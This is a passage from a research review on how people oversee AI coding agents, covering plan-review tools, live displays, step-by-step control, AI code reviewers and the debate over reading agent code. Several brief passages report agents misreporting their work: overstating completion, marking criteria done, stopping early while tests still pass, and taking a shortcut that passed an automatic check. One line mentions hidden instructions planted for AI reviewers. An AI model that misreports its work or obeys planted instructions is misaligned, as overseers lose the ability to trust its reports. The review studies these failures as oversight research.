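| I could judge the plan's assumptions | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| I trust the planning tool | 3.25 | 3.81 |
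| I would let the agent carry out this plan without further changes | 3.38 | 3.88 |

The result for control is fairly strong (p = 0.004). The test statistic was zero, so nobody felt less in control with Waypoint than with ordinary plan mode. The result for letting the agent proceed is weaker (p = 0.035). Felder and colleagues tested more than 20 questionnaire items separately, so we would expect about one to reach that level by chance. Workload ratings didn't differ significantly, even though the review took more than twice as long.

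Participants may have liked Waypoint partly because it was new. *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock, 2026) describes an experiment in which 48 people tried pairs of tools that differed only in appearance and in a label, "old" or "new". Up to 77% of participants preferred the tool labeled "new", and the label raised ratings of a search engine by up to 7.1%. *"Yours is better!"* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) found that people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a tool if they believed the researcher had made it. Waypoint's participants watched a tutorial about it first and could probably guess who had built it.

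Novelty and politeness are unlikely to explain all of the results. Ratings of control rose by 27%, and the largest increase by far was for feedback on specific parts, which Waypoint's comments are meant to allow. The 15% increase in willingness to let the agent proceed is closer to what the two biases might produce together.

The results on understanding are mixed. When participants had to choose between the tools, 15 of 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. But when they rated each tool separately, their ratings didn't differ significantly on how well they thought they understood the changes, understood the reasons, or could explain the plan to a colleague. Quiz scores didn't differ significantly either.

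The quiz could easily have missed a real improvement. Participants answered three questions from memory, two about how Karakeep works and only one about the plan. And with 16 people, a comparison of this kind has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is fairly large, about 0.7 standard deviations.

Aporia did seem to improve understanding. Kasibatla and colleagues had 14 programmers add features to a codebase with Aporia and with an ordinary planning agent. Their mental models were closer to the agent's code when they used Aporia. Answering questions may help people understand a design better than reading assumptions they can leave alone. But Aporia's users also worked with the finished implementation, while Waypoint's users stopped at the plan, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

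### Thirty-two implementations, no failed ticket tests

Felder and colleagues then had agents implement all 32 accepted plans without human help, each in its own workflow and in a fresh copy of Karakeep. They wrote 15 tests for the Trash and 13 for list ordering.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every ticket test | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Passed type checking (an automatic check that parts of the code fit together) | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
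| Broke none of Karakeep's existing tests | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Average number of test cases added | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Average time | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Average cost | $3.29 | $4.15 |

Agents also implemented the features 16 times without a plan and again passed every ticket test. Reviewing a plan therefore could not improve the results for the behavior these tests covered.

The tests covered the database and the server, but not the pages people use. The implementation of participant P1's ordinary plan passed every ticket test, even though the agent had stopped after the server work and left out the planned changes to the website and the mobile app. The code also failed type checking. P1 could not have prevented this by reading the plan more carefully, because the plan included the missing work. Anyone who looked for the feature on the website would probably have noticed that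 it was missing.

Felder and colleagues also checked whether agents carried out the 51 requests mentioned earlier, which concerned behavior, implementation or verification. Agents carried out 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with ordinary plan mode. If the requests were independent, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. But they may not be independent, because they came from only 18 sessions and an agent that stops early can leave several unfinished.

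Most of the difference concerns verification. Of the seven requests that agents didn't carry out with ordinary plan mode, six were about tests, final checks or delivering the work in small steps. P8, for instance, had asked the agent to finish by comparing the result with every requirement in the ticket. The agent put this in the plan but never did it. The seventh request was about the structure of the code. Both failures with Waypoint concerned the software itself. One agent left out the interface for restoring deleted items, and another ordered a list in a way the plan had ruled out. The study therefore gives good evidence that Waypoint's agents did more of the promised checking, but little evidence that they were better at building what people had asked for.

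Waypoint's instructions for carrying out the plan, rather than the review, may have led to the additional checking. They require the agent to work through the acceptance criteria and record the evidence for each one, so it keeps returning to the plan. The reminders that Liu and colleagues tested also helped agents fix more bugs, with no human reviewer involved.

Waypoint's completion records also need checking. The 16 plans contained 210 acceptance criteria. Agents left 49 for a person and marked the other 161, which they could check themselves, as complete. The agent that omitted the restore interface therefore also reported success on every criterion it could check. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) treats an agent's report of what it changed as a claim rather than evidence, because agents overstate what they have completed. Waypoint's records do include the command the agent ran, so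 a colleague can run it again.

### Limits of the comparison

Felder and colleagues compared two complete workflows. Waypoint differed from ordinary plan mode in the plan the agent wrote, the viewer in which the participant read it, and the instructions the agent followed afterwards. Any of these differences could have produced the results. Researchers could test the effect of the instructions separately by giving the 16 accepted Waypoint plans to agents without Waypoint's instructions for carrying them out. If the agents still kept nearly all their commitments, that would be due to the plans rather than the instructions. At about $3 a run, this test would cost around $50 and require no new participants.

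The study had few participants, most were early in their careers, and none knew the codebase. Experienced developers might have caught more problems with either tool. More importantly, Waypoint lists assumptions partly so that developers can correct them with knowledge the agent doesn't have, such as the finance office's rule. The participants had just encountered Karakeep and had little such knowledge, so the experiment may underestimate Waypoint.

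In another respect, the study may overestimate Waypoint's effect, because each participant reviewed only one Waypoint plan, right after a tutorial. People may get used to the colored boxes, as they do to approval prompts, and skim the assumptions by their fiftieth plan. Testing this would require a longer study.

The most serious limitation is that nobody planted errors in the plans, so the study can't show whether Waypoint helps people catch more errors. Participants made more corrections with Waypoint, but we don't know how many flaws either set of plans contained. A researcher could insert a false assumption into half of the plans and count how often people reject it. They would also have to count how often people reject true assumptions, because people who just object more often will catch more errors even if their judgment hasn't improved.

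### Ready to proceed, but on what grounds?

Participants were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan, but they didn't rate it as significantly more correct, and the quiz didn't show that they understood it better. Felder and colleagues argue that a developer only needs to judge a plan's scope, assumptions and evidence to authorize a change, and doesn't need to understand the whole codebase. They call this "justified delegation".

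This is a reasonable standard. Somebody can approve the deletion job without knowing how the database stores its records, as long as they know which records the university has to keep. But the experiment doesn't show that participants met the standard, because they only said they could judge the assumptions better and nobody tested whether they could. Participants also gave their ratings before the agents had written any code, so they couldn't have known that the agents would carry out more of their requests with Waypoint, which would have been a good reason to be more willing to proceed.

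A sense of control may be enough to make people more willing to accept a plan. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a set of three studies on forecasting, found that people were considerably more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. The amount of change allowed made little difference. People who could modify the forecasts were also more satisfied and more likely to believe that the algorithm forecast better than they did. Greater willingness to use the algorithm helped in those studies, because people performed better when they relied on it, but a similar willingness would do harm if it led a developer to approve a flawed plan.

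Better ratings don't always come with better results. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 24 people worked on spreadsheets with an agent, once with an editable plan mode and once without any plan. They preferred the plan mode and needed less refinement afterwards, but the finished workbooks did not differ notably. Waypoint's ticket tests showed a similar gap between experience and outcome, though spreadsheet users may care less about technical correctness than programmers do.

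Making people more willing to approve plans is justified only if the increase is larger for sound plans than for flawed ones. If Waypoint makes people half a point more willing in both cases, they will approve more flawed plans, much as people in the earlier web-agent study became surer of wrong answers. Felder and colleagues could look for a hint in their existing data. If participants became more willing because they had corrected something, the increase should be larger among those who made corrections.

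If a developer spends all of the additional 9.8 minutes on the review, Waypoint has to save at least that much time per plan, on average, to be worthwhile. It would have to prevent one mistake that takes an hour to fix in about 16% of plans, or one that takes five hours in about 3%. The additional 86 cents for the implementation hardly matters by comparison. Participants reached a similar conclusion. P16, for example, would use Waypoint for a new feature and ordinary plan mode for a small bug fix.

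## Testing live results and step-by-step control

Waypoint's users could judge only a plan. A reviewer has more evidence if the tool shows what the code does as it runs, or pauses the agent between steps. Researchers first tested these ideas on AI assistants that suggest code or analyze data, and later on agents.

### Watching values change

A **live programming** display shows the values of a program's variables beside the code and updates them after every edit. Suppose the university wants to know which course has the most enrollments. If several courses tie, it wants the first in alphabetical order. An assistant writes this function:

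```python
def most_popular(enrollments):
    counts = {}
    for course in enrollments:
        counts[course] = counts.get(course, 0) + 1
    return max(counts, key=counts.get)
```

The code counts the enrollments in each course and returns the course with the highest count. The developer tries it on five enrollments, in the order Physics, Biology, Physics, Biology, Art, and gets "Physics", which looks plausible. But a live display also shows the final value of `counts` next to the fourth line:

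`{'Physics': 2, 'Biology': 2, 'Art': 1}`

Two courses have the same count, so the answer should be "Biology". Python's `max` returns the first of several equal items, and Physics came first in the list. To find this bug by reading the code, the developer has to think of ties and know how `max` handles them, whereas with the live display they only have to notice the two 2s. The display would not have exposed the bug if the sample data had contained no tie.

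In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues used a very similar bug. They gave 17 programmers, most of them students, five AI suggestions for each of two tasks. One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a text, breaking ties alphabetically, and all five suggestions were wrong. The other was to calculate statistics from a table of data about dogs, and two suggestions were right. Eight people had a live display, while the other nine could run the code and print any values. Everyone had ten minutes per task.

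All six failures to judge the code correctly came from the group without the live display. On the letter task, three people submitted a wrong solution they believed was right. One had never run the code. Another trusted a comment in the code that ties would be resolved alphabetically, but they weren't. On the data task, three people ran out of time before they could tell which suggestions worked.

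Neither result is statistically significant (p = 0.206 for each task). With groups this small, three failures would all fall in the same group by chance about one time in five. The evidence looks stronger when the tasks are combined: five of the nine people without the display failed at least once, and none of the eight with it did. A gap that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But this calculation mixes two kinds of failure, and the researchers didn't make this comparison.

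The way people found the bug makes the effect more believable. Five of the eight people with the live display noticed the tie in the intermediate values, compared with one person in the other group. The display didn't make people significantly more confident, unlike the checklist in the web-agent study. However, both tasks involved short, self-contained programs. An agent's change across twenty files is much harder to show this way, because somebody has to choose what to run and which of thousands of values to display.

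### Highlighting doubtful code

Other displays direct the reader to the parts most likely to be wrong. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, so a tool can highlight the tokens with the lowest probabilities. But a low probability may only mean that several choices were good, as with a variable name. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with highlighting the tokens that programmers were likely to change. To find those tokens, the researchers had six programmers correct each piece of code and highlighted whatever at least four of them had changed.

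Thirty other programmers then corrected three pieces of faulty code, one with each kind of highlighting and one with none. They had up to ten minutes for each.

| | No highlights | Tokens the model was unsure of | Tokens people tended to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Highlighting the model's uncertainty did not help participants. They were significantly faster with highlights on what people tended to change than with highlights on the model's uncertainty, but the advantage over no highlights fell just short of significance (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed could be due to chance (p = 0.145).

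This was also a best case because the highlights came from people who had already corrected the same code. A real tool would have to predict the corrections, and it would not learn from mistakes that programmers usually overlook.

Highlights also can't mark code that is missing. In one task, people could pass every available test by deleting a highlighted zero, but the program still mishandled a special case. Three of the nine people with these highlights submitted that incomplete solution, as did two of the eleven without highlights. Several participants said they took a lack of highlighting as a sign that the code was correct. Likewise, in the enrollment bug, a tool could highlight the division but not the missing check for courses without seats.

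Highlighting has since reached working code review tools. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes one that marked the code behind a model's estimate of a change's risk. The paper reports that 48 of the 55 user responses were negative. People with complaints are more likely to respond, but some of the complaints identify real faults. The tool highlighted test files and routine code, and a highlight could mark code that had *lowered* the risk estimate.

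*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a newer tool that ranks the parts of an agent's diff by how much they need review. Its evaluation compared the rankings with an existing AI reviewer on 298 diffs and tracked how many people adopted the tool. Neither measure shows whether reviewers find more errors when they follow the ranking.

### Finding errors in reasoning and traces

The clearest evidence that a display can help people catch errors comes from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), in which 125 people checked a language model's step-by-step reasoning in one of several formats. They detected 73.5% of errors in ordinary text, 80.6% in an interactive version of the text, and 85.6% in an interactive graph. People using the graph also answered about seven seconds faster than those reading ordinary text. But each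 answer took only about a minute, so the result may not carry over to agent runs that take an hour to review.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested VibeTrace, a display of agents' traces. Twenty people who had used coding agents answered multiple-choice questions about ten real traces, shown either in VibeTrace or as the usual terminal output. The researchers measured accuracy and response time, and concluded that VibeTrace helped people locate errors and their causes more effectively. However, participants who were asked where the agent went wrong already knew there was an error, while a reviewer at work has to suspect one before looking for it.

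A display can make a developer suspicious of an agent's change. *Rasoi* (2026) presents a tool that draws the structure of a codebase before and after the change. One developer had asked Cursor to split a program into new modules, but the drawing showed no new parts. This made the developer skeptical before running the code, which turned out to be broken. Running it would have revealed the problem anyway, so the drawing saved little time. The drawing would be more useful for a change that runs without errors but isn't what the developer asked for.

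### Editing the assistant's steps

People can also correct the work while it is in progress. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this. The researchers built two data analysis assistants and compared them with an ordinary chat assistant that solved the whole task and then took corrections. Stepwise handled one step at a time, listing its assumptions for the user to edit before it wrote that step's code. Phasewise handled the whole task in three stages: assumptions, plan and code.

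Eighteen experienced Python users did two tasks with each assistant. Every task contained two problems that the AI would get wrong without help. In one task, for example, participants had to find the five highest-rated Nivea products, but the AI overlooked Nivea's sub-brands and didn't clean up the column of ratings. The researchers told participants that they were responsible for finding such mistakes.

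Participants felt significantly more in control with Stepwise and Phasewise than with chat, and found it easier to check the work. But in 31 of the 108 tasks, they said they were done when a problem remained. This happened in 13 of the 36 tasks with chat, 10 of 36 with Phasewise and 8 of 36 with Stepwise, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.606). If Stepwise reduces such mistakes from 13 to 8 in 36 tasks, a study would need about 170 tasks per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

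One participant said they would "just go with it" when the chat assistant's assumptions were fixed, but that being able to edit assumptions made them more critical. Others found the editing tiresome. Some preferred to see a result first and correct it afterwards, and several wanted to know what Stepwise was going to do next. People also avoided correcting early steps because the assistant would then regenerate the later ones and discard their edits.

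### Pausing a spreadsheet agent

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, a 2026 paper by Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues at the University of Southern California and Microsoft, applies the same idea to Pista, an agent that runs inside Excel. Pista pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause, the user sees the formula, the cells it reads and changes, and an explanation. The user can then ask questions or request a correction, and Pista keeps the original version for comparison.

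The team first watched eight people use a simpler prototype. All eight liked being able to correct a single step, but five hesitated to do so because they couldn't predict how a change would affect the rest of the spreadsheet. Pista therefore keeps both versions, and 15 of the 16 people in the later comparison used that feature.

Those 16 people, mostly graduate students, did one financial task with Pista and another with a version that made all the changes at once and summarized them. They rated Pista as more helpful and easier to control. They also explained what the agent had done more fully after using Pista, making an average of 4.4 relevant points compared with 2.9 (p = 0.015). These explanations are better evidence of understanding than ratings, although participants could have been repeating what Pista had just shown them.

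The results for errors are much weaker. People met 53% of the task's requirements with Pista and 50% without it. An average of 2.12 issues were found per session with Pista and 1.75 without it, a difference of about six issues across all 16 sessions. These counts include issues that Pista itself flagged, and Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for the difference.

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people can oversee an agent properly only by taking part in its decisions as it makes them, and that better tools for reviewing the result afterwards won't achieve this. They say that people caught errors they would have missed in a later review. Their evidence for this comes from interviews with participants, one of whom said that their result would have been zero if they hadn't gone back and looked.

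### Sharing a plan with an agent

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a document editor in which a researcher and an agent carry out a plan together. Researchers can assign each step to the agent or do it themselves, run the steps one by one or all at once, and edit a result before the agent uses it. For example, a researcher might remove irrelevant papers from the agent's search results before the agent summarizes the rest.

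Sixteen researchers used Cocoa and a chat assistant with the same underlying agent on questions from their own projects. They found Cocoa easier to steer (a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for chat), but no easier to use and no more useful. They spent more of the session editing the agent's results with Cocoa than with chat (15% compared with 3%) and less of it inspecting the agent's output (34% compared with 54%).

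Feng and colleagues interpret this as a shift from passive reading to active engagement. But people also find errors by reading the output, and the study didn't measure whether they found more or fewer. The questions came from unfinished research, so there was often no correct answer to compare with.

### Which studies counted errors

The studies differ in whether they measured errors at all.

| Study | Measure of errors | Reliable improvement in that measure? |
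|---|---|---|
| Ferdowsi and colleagues (live values) | Whether people judged the code correctly | No |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues (highlights) | Tests the corrected code passed | No |
| *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* | Errors people detected | Yes |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues (editable steps) | Problems left when people said they were done | No |
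| Sabouri and colleagues (Pista) | Issues that people or the tool found | Not tested |
| Feng and colleagues (Cocoa) | None | |

All three studies of step-by-step control found that people felt more in control. None established that they caught more errors.

### Taking part or reviewing afterwards

The case for taking part is that an error can be obvious when the agent makes it and hard to see later. A wrong spreadsheet formula is easy to check on its own, but by the end of the run its results may have spread through hundreds of cells. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, so oversight has to happen during the run. The experiment by He and colleagues offers some support, since approving each action led to more correct results on the Japan trip task, but it led to slightly fewer on the alarm task.

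Pista's comparison can't show whether people benefited from taking part while the agent worked or from having more information. People using Pista saw the work earlier, but they also saw formulas and explanations that the other version didn't show. A fairer test would let the agent finish and then show reviewers the same steps, formulas and explanations. If they caught just as many errors, the benefit would have come from the information rather than from taking part. Sabouri and colleagues rejected the idea of improving review after the agent finishes, but they didn't test it.

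Actively checking an agent's work also doesn't guarantee that people find errors. The 36 people in *Looks Fine to Me* ran tests and inspected outputs, but often failed to produce the specific evidence needed to expose a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot.

Taking part may make people check the finished work less. One of Pista's users trusted it more and "didn't feel the need to be as thorough", and a Stepwise user said much the same. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers who had watched an agent search for relevant code later reviewed that search for only 7% of its responses. Skipping the review is reasonable if they watched carefully, but someone who approved ten steps without much thought may also feel that they have already checked the work.

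The cost in attention depends on how long the steps are. Suppose that an agent takes n steps of t minutes each, and that in a share p of runs it makes one error, equally likely at any step, which the reviewer would notice either during the run or at the end. A reviewer who looks only at the end has the agent redo everything from the faulty step on, which is (n + 1)/2 steps on average. A reviewer who looks after every step has it redo only one. The n − 1 extra pauses together save p × t × (n − 1)/2 minutes, so pausing saves time only if

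p × t/2 > c

where c is the time that each extra pause takes. If 40% of runs contain an error and steps take 5 minutes, each pause saves one minute. If steps take 30 minutes, each pause saves six. And the pause takes up a person's time, while most of the saving is the agent's.

This result would change if pausing caught more errors. With ten steps of 5 minutes and pauses of 2 minutes, the nine extra pauses take 18 minutes and save 9. Suppose an error missed in the final check wastes 300 minutes. Pausing then breaks even if it catches such an error in 3% of runs. Even a small improvement in detection could therefore justify pausing, but the studies of Pista and Cocoa didn't establish one. The benefit could also disappear if people checked the finished work slightly less carefully.

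Many people would rather let the agent run. Two Cocoa users ran all the steps at once so they could work on something else, since they could correct the results later. Most participants in the lab study also gave every step to the agent, some because they were curious and one because time was short. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, they kept more steps for themselves, especially those that involved strategy, argument or close reading. They seem to have wanted to do the steps that needed their judgment rather than approve all the others.

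Kazemitabaar and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Sabouri and colleagues. They suggest that an assistant should first attempt the whole task without interruption, then give the user many points at which to check and correct its work. That way, users don't have to make decisions before they can see the consequences. This works well for analyzing a copy of some data, but not for sending an email or deleting records, which a later correction can't undo.

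Pausing at every step becomes impractical with many agents. Sumner ran about 64 instances of Claude on the Bun port. If each had paused every ten minutes, Sumner would have faced a new decision about every nine seconds. Feng and colleagues also warn that people may disengage if their only role is to approve one step after another. Zhou (2025), in *OrchVis*, proposes that people supervise goals instead. A program checks whether each agent has met its goals, and the user looks at individual steps only when something conflicts or fails. Zhou hasn't tested this design with users, and it depends on someone stating the right goals.

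The case for taking part is stronger when the aim is for people to understand the work. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared an agent that wrote the code for a website with a chatbot that left the writing to the user. The agent initially helped people complete the task, but they understood their code much less well, as measured by questions about that code and a follow-up task without the agent. However, the chatbot users had written the code themselves, which is much more involvement than approving an agent's steps.

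A tool can also pause only where a person's decision matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes an experiment that uses a model of the time involved to choose when to ask for confirmation, and compares this with asking only at the end. In the job that deletes old enrollment records, the best time to ask is after the agent has selected the students but before it deletes anything, so that the reviewer can spot the reversed comparison from the list of dates.

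## Whether people should read less and check differently

The tools described so far help people read or follow an agent's work, but developers disagree about how much of it people need to read.

### Reading every line that ships

Matteo Collina, who chairs the technical steering committee of Node.js, a widely used platform for running JavaScript, argues for full reading in Adventures in Nodeland's *The Human in the Loop* (2026). Collina's first instinct is to hand a bug or a new feature to AI, but Collina reviews every line before it ships. For a security fix, the reviewer has to check whether the change really stops the attack and whether the AI missed an unusual case, even if the tests pass. Whoever repairs the program when it breaks at 3 a.m. also needs to know how it works. Collina admits to shipping contributions without fully understanding them, and says this made the later bugs harder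 to fix every time.

Agents write more code than anyone can read. In *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, Zechner (2026) argues that developers should respond by producing less code instead of reading less of it. People make mistakes too, but they write slowly, which limits how many mistakes they can add in a day. Zechner therefore proposes capping agents' daily code at the amount the developer can review. At 200 lines an hour, two hours of reading a day would allow 400 lines. Closer involvement may also make reading easier. The programmer ezyang (2026) treats the agent as a very fast typist and points out that nobody complains about having to read code they just wrote.

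A cap like this slows a team down. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026). A team that reads everything gives up much of that speed, and it still can't tell from the approvals whether anyone is following the rule.

### An owner for every change

Osmani once advised developers to review every line of generated code and no longer does. In the new essay, every change still needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it, but that person doesn't have to read it all. Programmers already trust some code they never read, such as the output of older code generators, because those tools behave predictably enough for someone to certify them. An agent may answer the same request differently each time, so the trust has to come from the checks around it.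 How soon a team can stop reading depends on what it costs to check unread work and what it costs to undo a failure that the checks miss. (Osmani helps build a tool that writes code, and says so.)

This is less demanding than Collina's rule, but it leaves the owner with the hardest decision, which is how closely to look at each change. According to the cost-benefit model, people get this wrong after a run of outputs that seemed fine.

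### Never reading the code

Martin's *Human PR Review Is Next* (2026) goes further and starts from the rule "I will not read a line of this code". Martin concedes that this isn't safe yet, but uses it to force the development of other checks. A program blocks predictable faults, such as tests that don't really test anything, and several AI models review each change. Martin still writes the requirements and tries out the result. For a service that reports football scores, that means checking that the scores match the game, that no passwords have leaked into the logs, and that answers arrive within 200 milliseconds.

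Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, makes the academic case for this approach, arguing that required human approval of agent-written code becomes a rubber stamp because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. Monperrus would let agents approve most changes and reserve human review for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must answer. Depierre (2026), in *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, also doubts that human review can make up for agents' mistakes, but sees this as a reason not to use AI for coding.

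Monperrus is probably right about many approvals, given how few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. But the evidence that agents can take over is weaker. Much of it comes from SWE-bench, which measures whether agents can fix bugs already reported, whereas a reviewer has to find unreported ones.

Checking only what a program does also misses security holes. *Who's reading the code your AI writes?* (Craycraft, 2026) cites the security company Veracode's finding that 44% of AI coding tasks introduced a vulnerability, even when the code ran fine. Martin's question about leaked passwords would catch one such problem, but only because he thought to ask it.

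*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a subtler failure in a biology laboratory. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged those. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. With another set of flies, the same code could have given a wrong answer.

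Review also serves purposes other than finding bugs. *Fragments* (2026), a post on the programmer Martin Fowler's site, quotes someone who ran a council reviewing programming interfaces at Firebase for five and a half years. They said the council's most valuable feedback was never about a bug, and was more often that a proposal contradicted what the company had shipped the previous quarter. Monperrus replies that such questions belong in design documents and separate architecture reviews, and that agents can explain each change to the team when it merges. The first point is reasonable, but the second assumes that people will read the explanations, although they already skim the plans. Martin is more candid and says that teams will have to find another way to learn the codebase.

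### Responsibility without time or authority

Passi and Singh think the usual remedy of putting a human in the loop isn't enough. To step in at the right time, people need to know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, and have real control over it. A pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. Companies tend to add a confirmation prompt because it is easier to build than a readable account of the agent's work. In one run the report describes, five agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

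A person who must approve such work without the means to judge it becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they couldn't have prevented. Passi and Singh want organizations to give reviewers time, training and relevant expertise, and to decide in advance who may stop an agent or require it to start again. This is a problem for both Collina and Osmani, because a company can order its staff to read every line, or name an owner for every change, without giving anyone more time. The fieldwork shows convincingly how oversight fails, but it doesn't measure how many more errors people would catch with more time.

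Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. An amendment postponed this requirement to December 2, 2027 for systems with sensitive uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Ordinary coding agents mostly fall outside this requirement. Awareness may not help much anyway, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't reliably prevent automation bias.

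### What AI reviewers catch

Martin's and Monperrus's proposals depend on how well AI can review code. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested this on 1,000 real bugs from open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the change was merged, and people reported the other half afterwards. The AI reviewers saw each change with the bug still in it and didn't know that there was one.

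| AI model | Found, of bugs that human reviewers had caught | Found, of bugs that surfaced after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |

(These figures count only each reviewer's first five comments.)

The best model found 71.9% of the bugs overall, up from 47.7% for the version released about five months earlier. Yang and colleagues compare this with 50% for people and calculate that people and the best model together would catch 82.1%. But people score 50% only because the researchers put equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and bugs that everyone had missed into the test. A more useful figure is that the model found 64.2% of the bugs everyone had missed. It also missed a fifth of those that people had caught.

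Results were up to 25.5% worse on two large private codebases at one company. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Osmani reports a similarly modest result from Anthropic, which found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) is compatible with the good results, even though the best systems it tested found only about a third of known defects. Most of the difference comes from the choice of models and bugs. All the bugs in *CR-Bench-v2* had surfaced after merging, and one of the two best systems, which used GPT-5 mini, found 33.7% of them. In the table above, the same model found 33.4% of such bugs. The two figures are this close partly by luck, because the two studies ran the model differently.

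Researchers know less about false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and Yang and colleagues checked only whether one of them described the known bug. Pereira and colleagues had AI judges rate every comment. By that measure, about one in five comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were not useful. The other 78% were useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. Osmani reports that engineers at Anthropic mark fewer than 1% of the AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. The true error rate could be higher, because engineers may not check every finding or bother to mark the false alarms they ignore.

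### When author and reviewer make the same mistake

An AI reviewer is less useful if it misses the same errors as the agent that wrote the code. Martin and Monperrus both recommend using different models, which should share fewer blind spots. When Yang and colleagues tried this, three combined reviews by different models found 59.8% of the bugs, and three by the same model found 60.8%. A single review by that model found 57.3%, or 62.7% if the prompt asked it to be more comprehensive. The better prompt cost about the same as the ordinary one, while the three combined reviews cost more than three times as much.

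The test shows that mixing models adds little when the author is a person, but it doesn't settle the question because many of the changes date from before coding agents existed. A different model might help more when an AI wrote the change.

Some review mistakes come from information that every reviewer sees. In one case, a code comment and the description of the change both described what the code was supposed to do, and every model approved the code even though it didn't do that. Hiding the author's explanation from the reviewer, as Sumner did for the Bun port, removes some of this influence. Monperrus also warns that an attacker could hide instructions to the AI reviewer in the code, and that nobody has fully solved this problem.

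Adding reviewers doesn't help catch errors that depend on a fact none of them has. Suppose that 20 of every 100 changes contain an error, and that 5 of these break rules that appear in neither the request nor the code, such as the finance office's need for old enrollment records. If an AI reviewer finds 70% of the other 15, between 9 and 10 errors remain. A second reviewer whose misses are unrelated to the first's would bring this down to about 6, but no number of further reviewers would bring it below 5.

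### Ten changes and one hour

People who can't read everything can choose what to read. In an earlier essay, Osmani suggests asking how much damage a change could do, how long the code will last, and how many people need to understand it. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers do worse on large changes, on bug fixes, and on changes that mix code with tests and settings, so people should look at those more closely. Yang and colleagues would let AI merge changes unattended only if they are small and a mistake would do little harm.

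Suppose a developer at the university has one hour to review ten changes from agents, 1,575 lines in all. At 200 lines an hour, reading everything would take almost eight hours. The developer first spends ten minutes sorting the changes into three levels of review. At level 1, only automated tests and an AI reviewer check the change. At level 2, the developer also checks what the change does. At level 3, the developer also reads every line.

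| Change | Lines | What could go wrong | Level | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old enrollment records | 60 | The university loses records it needs | 3 | 18 |
| Change who can see grades | 40 | Strangers see private grades | 3 | 12 |
| Fix how fees are rounded | 20 | Students pay the wrong amount | 3 | 6 |
| Rewrite the waiting list | 600 | Students lose their places | 3 | 180 (postponed) |
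| Show how full each course is | 25 | Students can't enroll | 2 | 4 |
| Send reminder emails | 80 | Thousands of people get the wrong email | 2 | 5 |
| Speed up the course search | 200 | Some courses don't appear | 2 | 5 |
| Reword a help page | 10 | The text is confusing | 1 | 0 |
| Rename a function everywhere | 240 | The program doesn't compile | 1 | 0 |
| Add a chart for staff | 300 | Staff see a wrong chart | 1 | 0 |

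The developer reads only 120 lines. For the level 2 changes, they open a course without seats, look at one email and the list of recipients, and compare old and new search results. The waiting list change would take three hours to read, so they have to leave it for later. Meanwhile, the agent could split it into four parts of about 150 lines. Reviewers may then also read it in a more orderly way, because they mostly read from the first file to the last only when a change has fewer than 175 lines, according to research cited in *Modern Code Review*.

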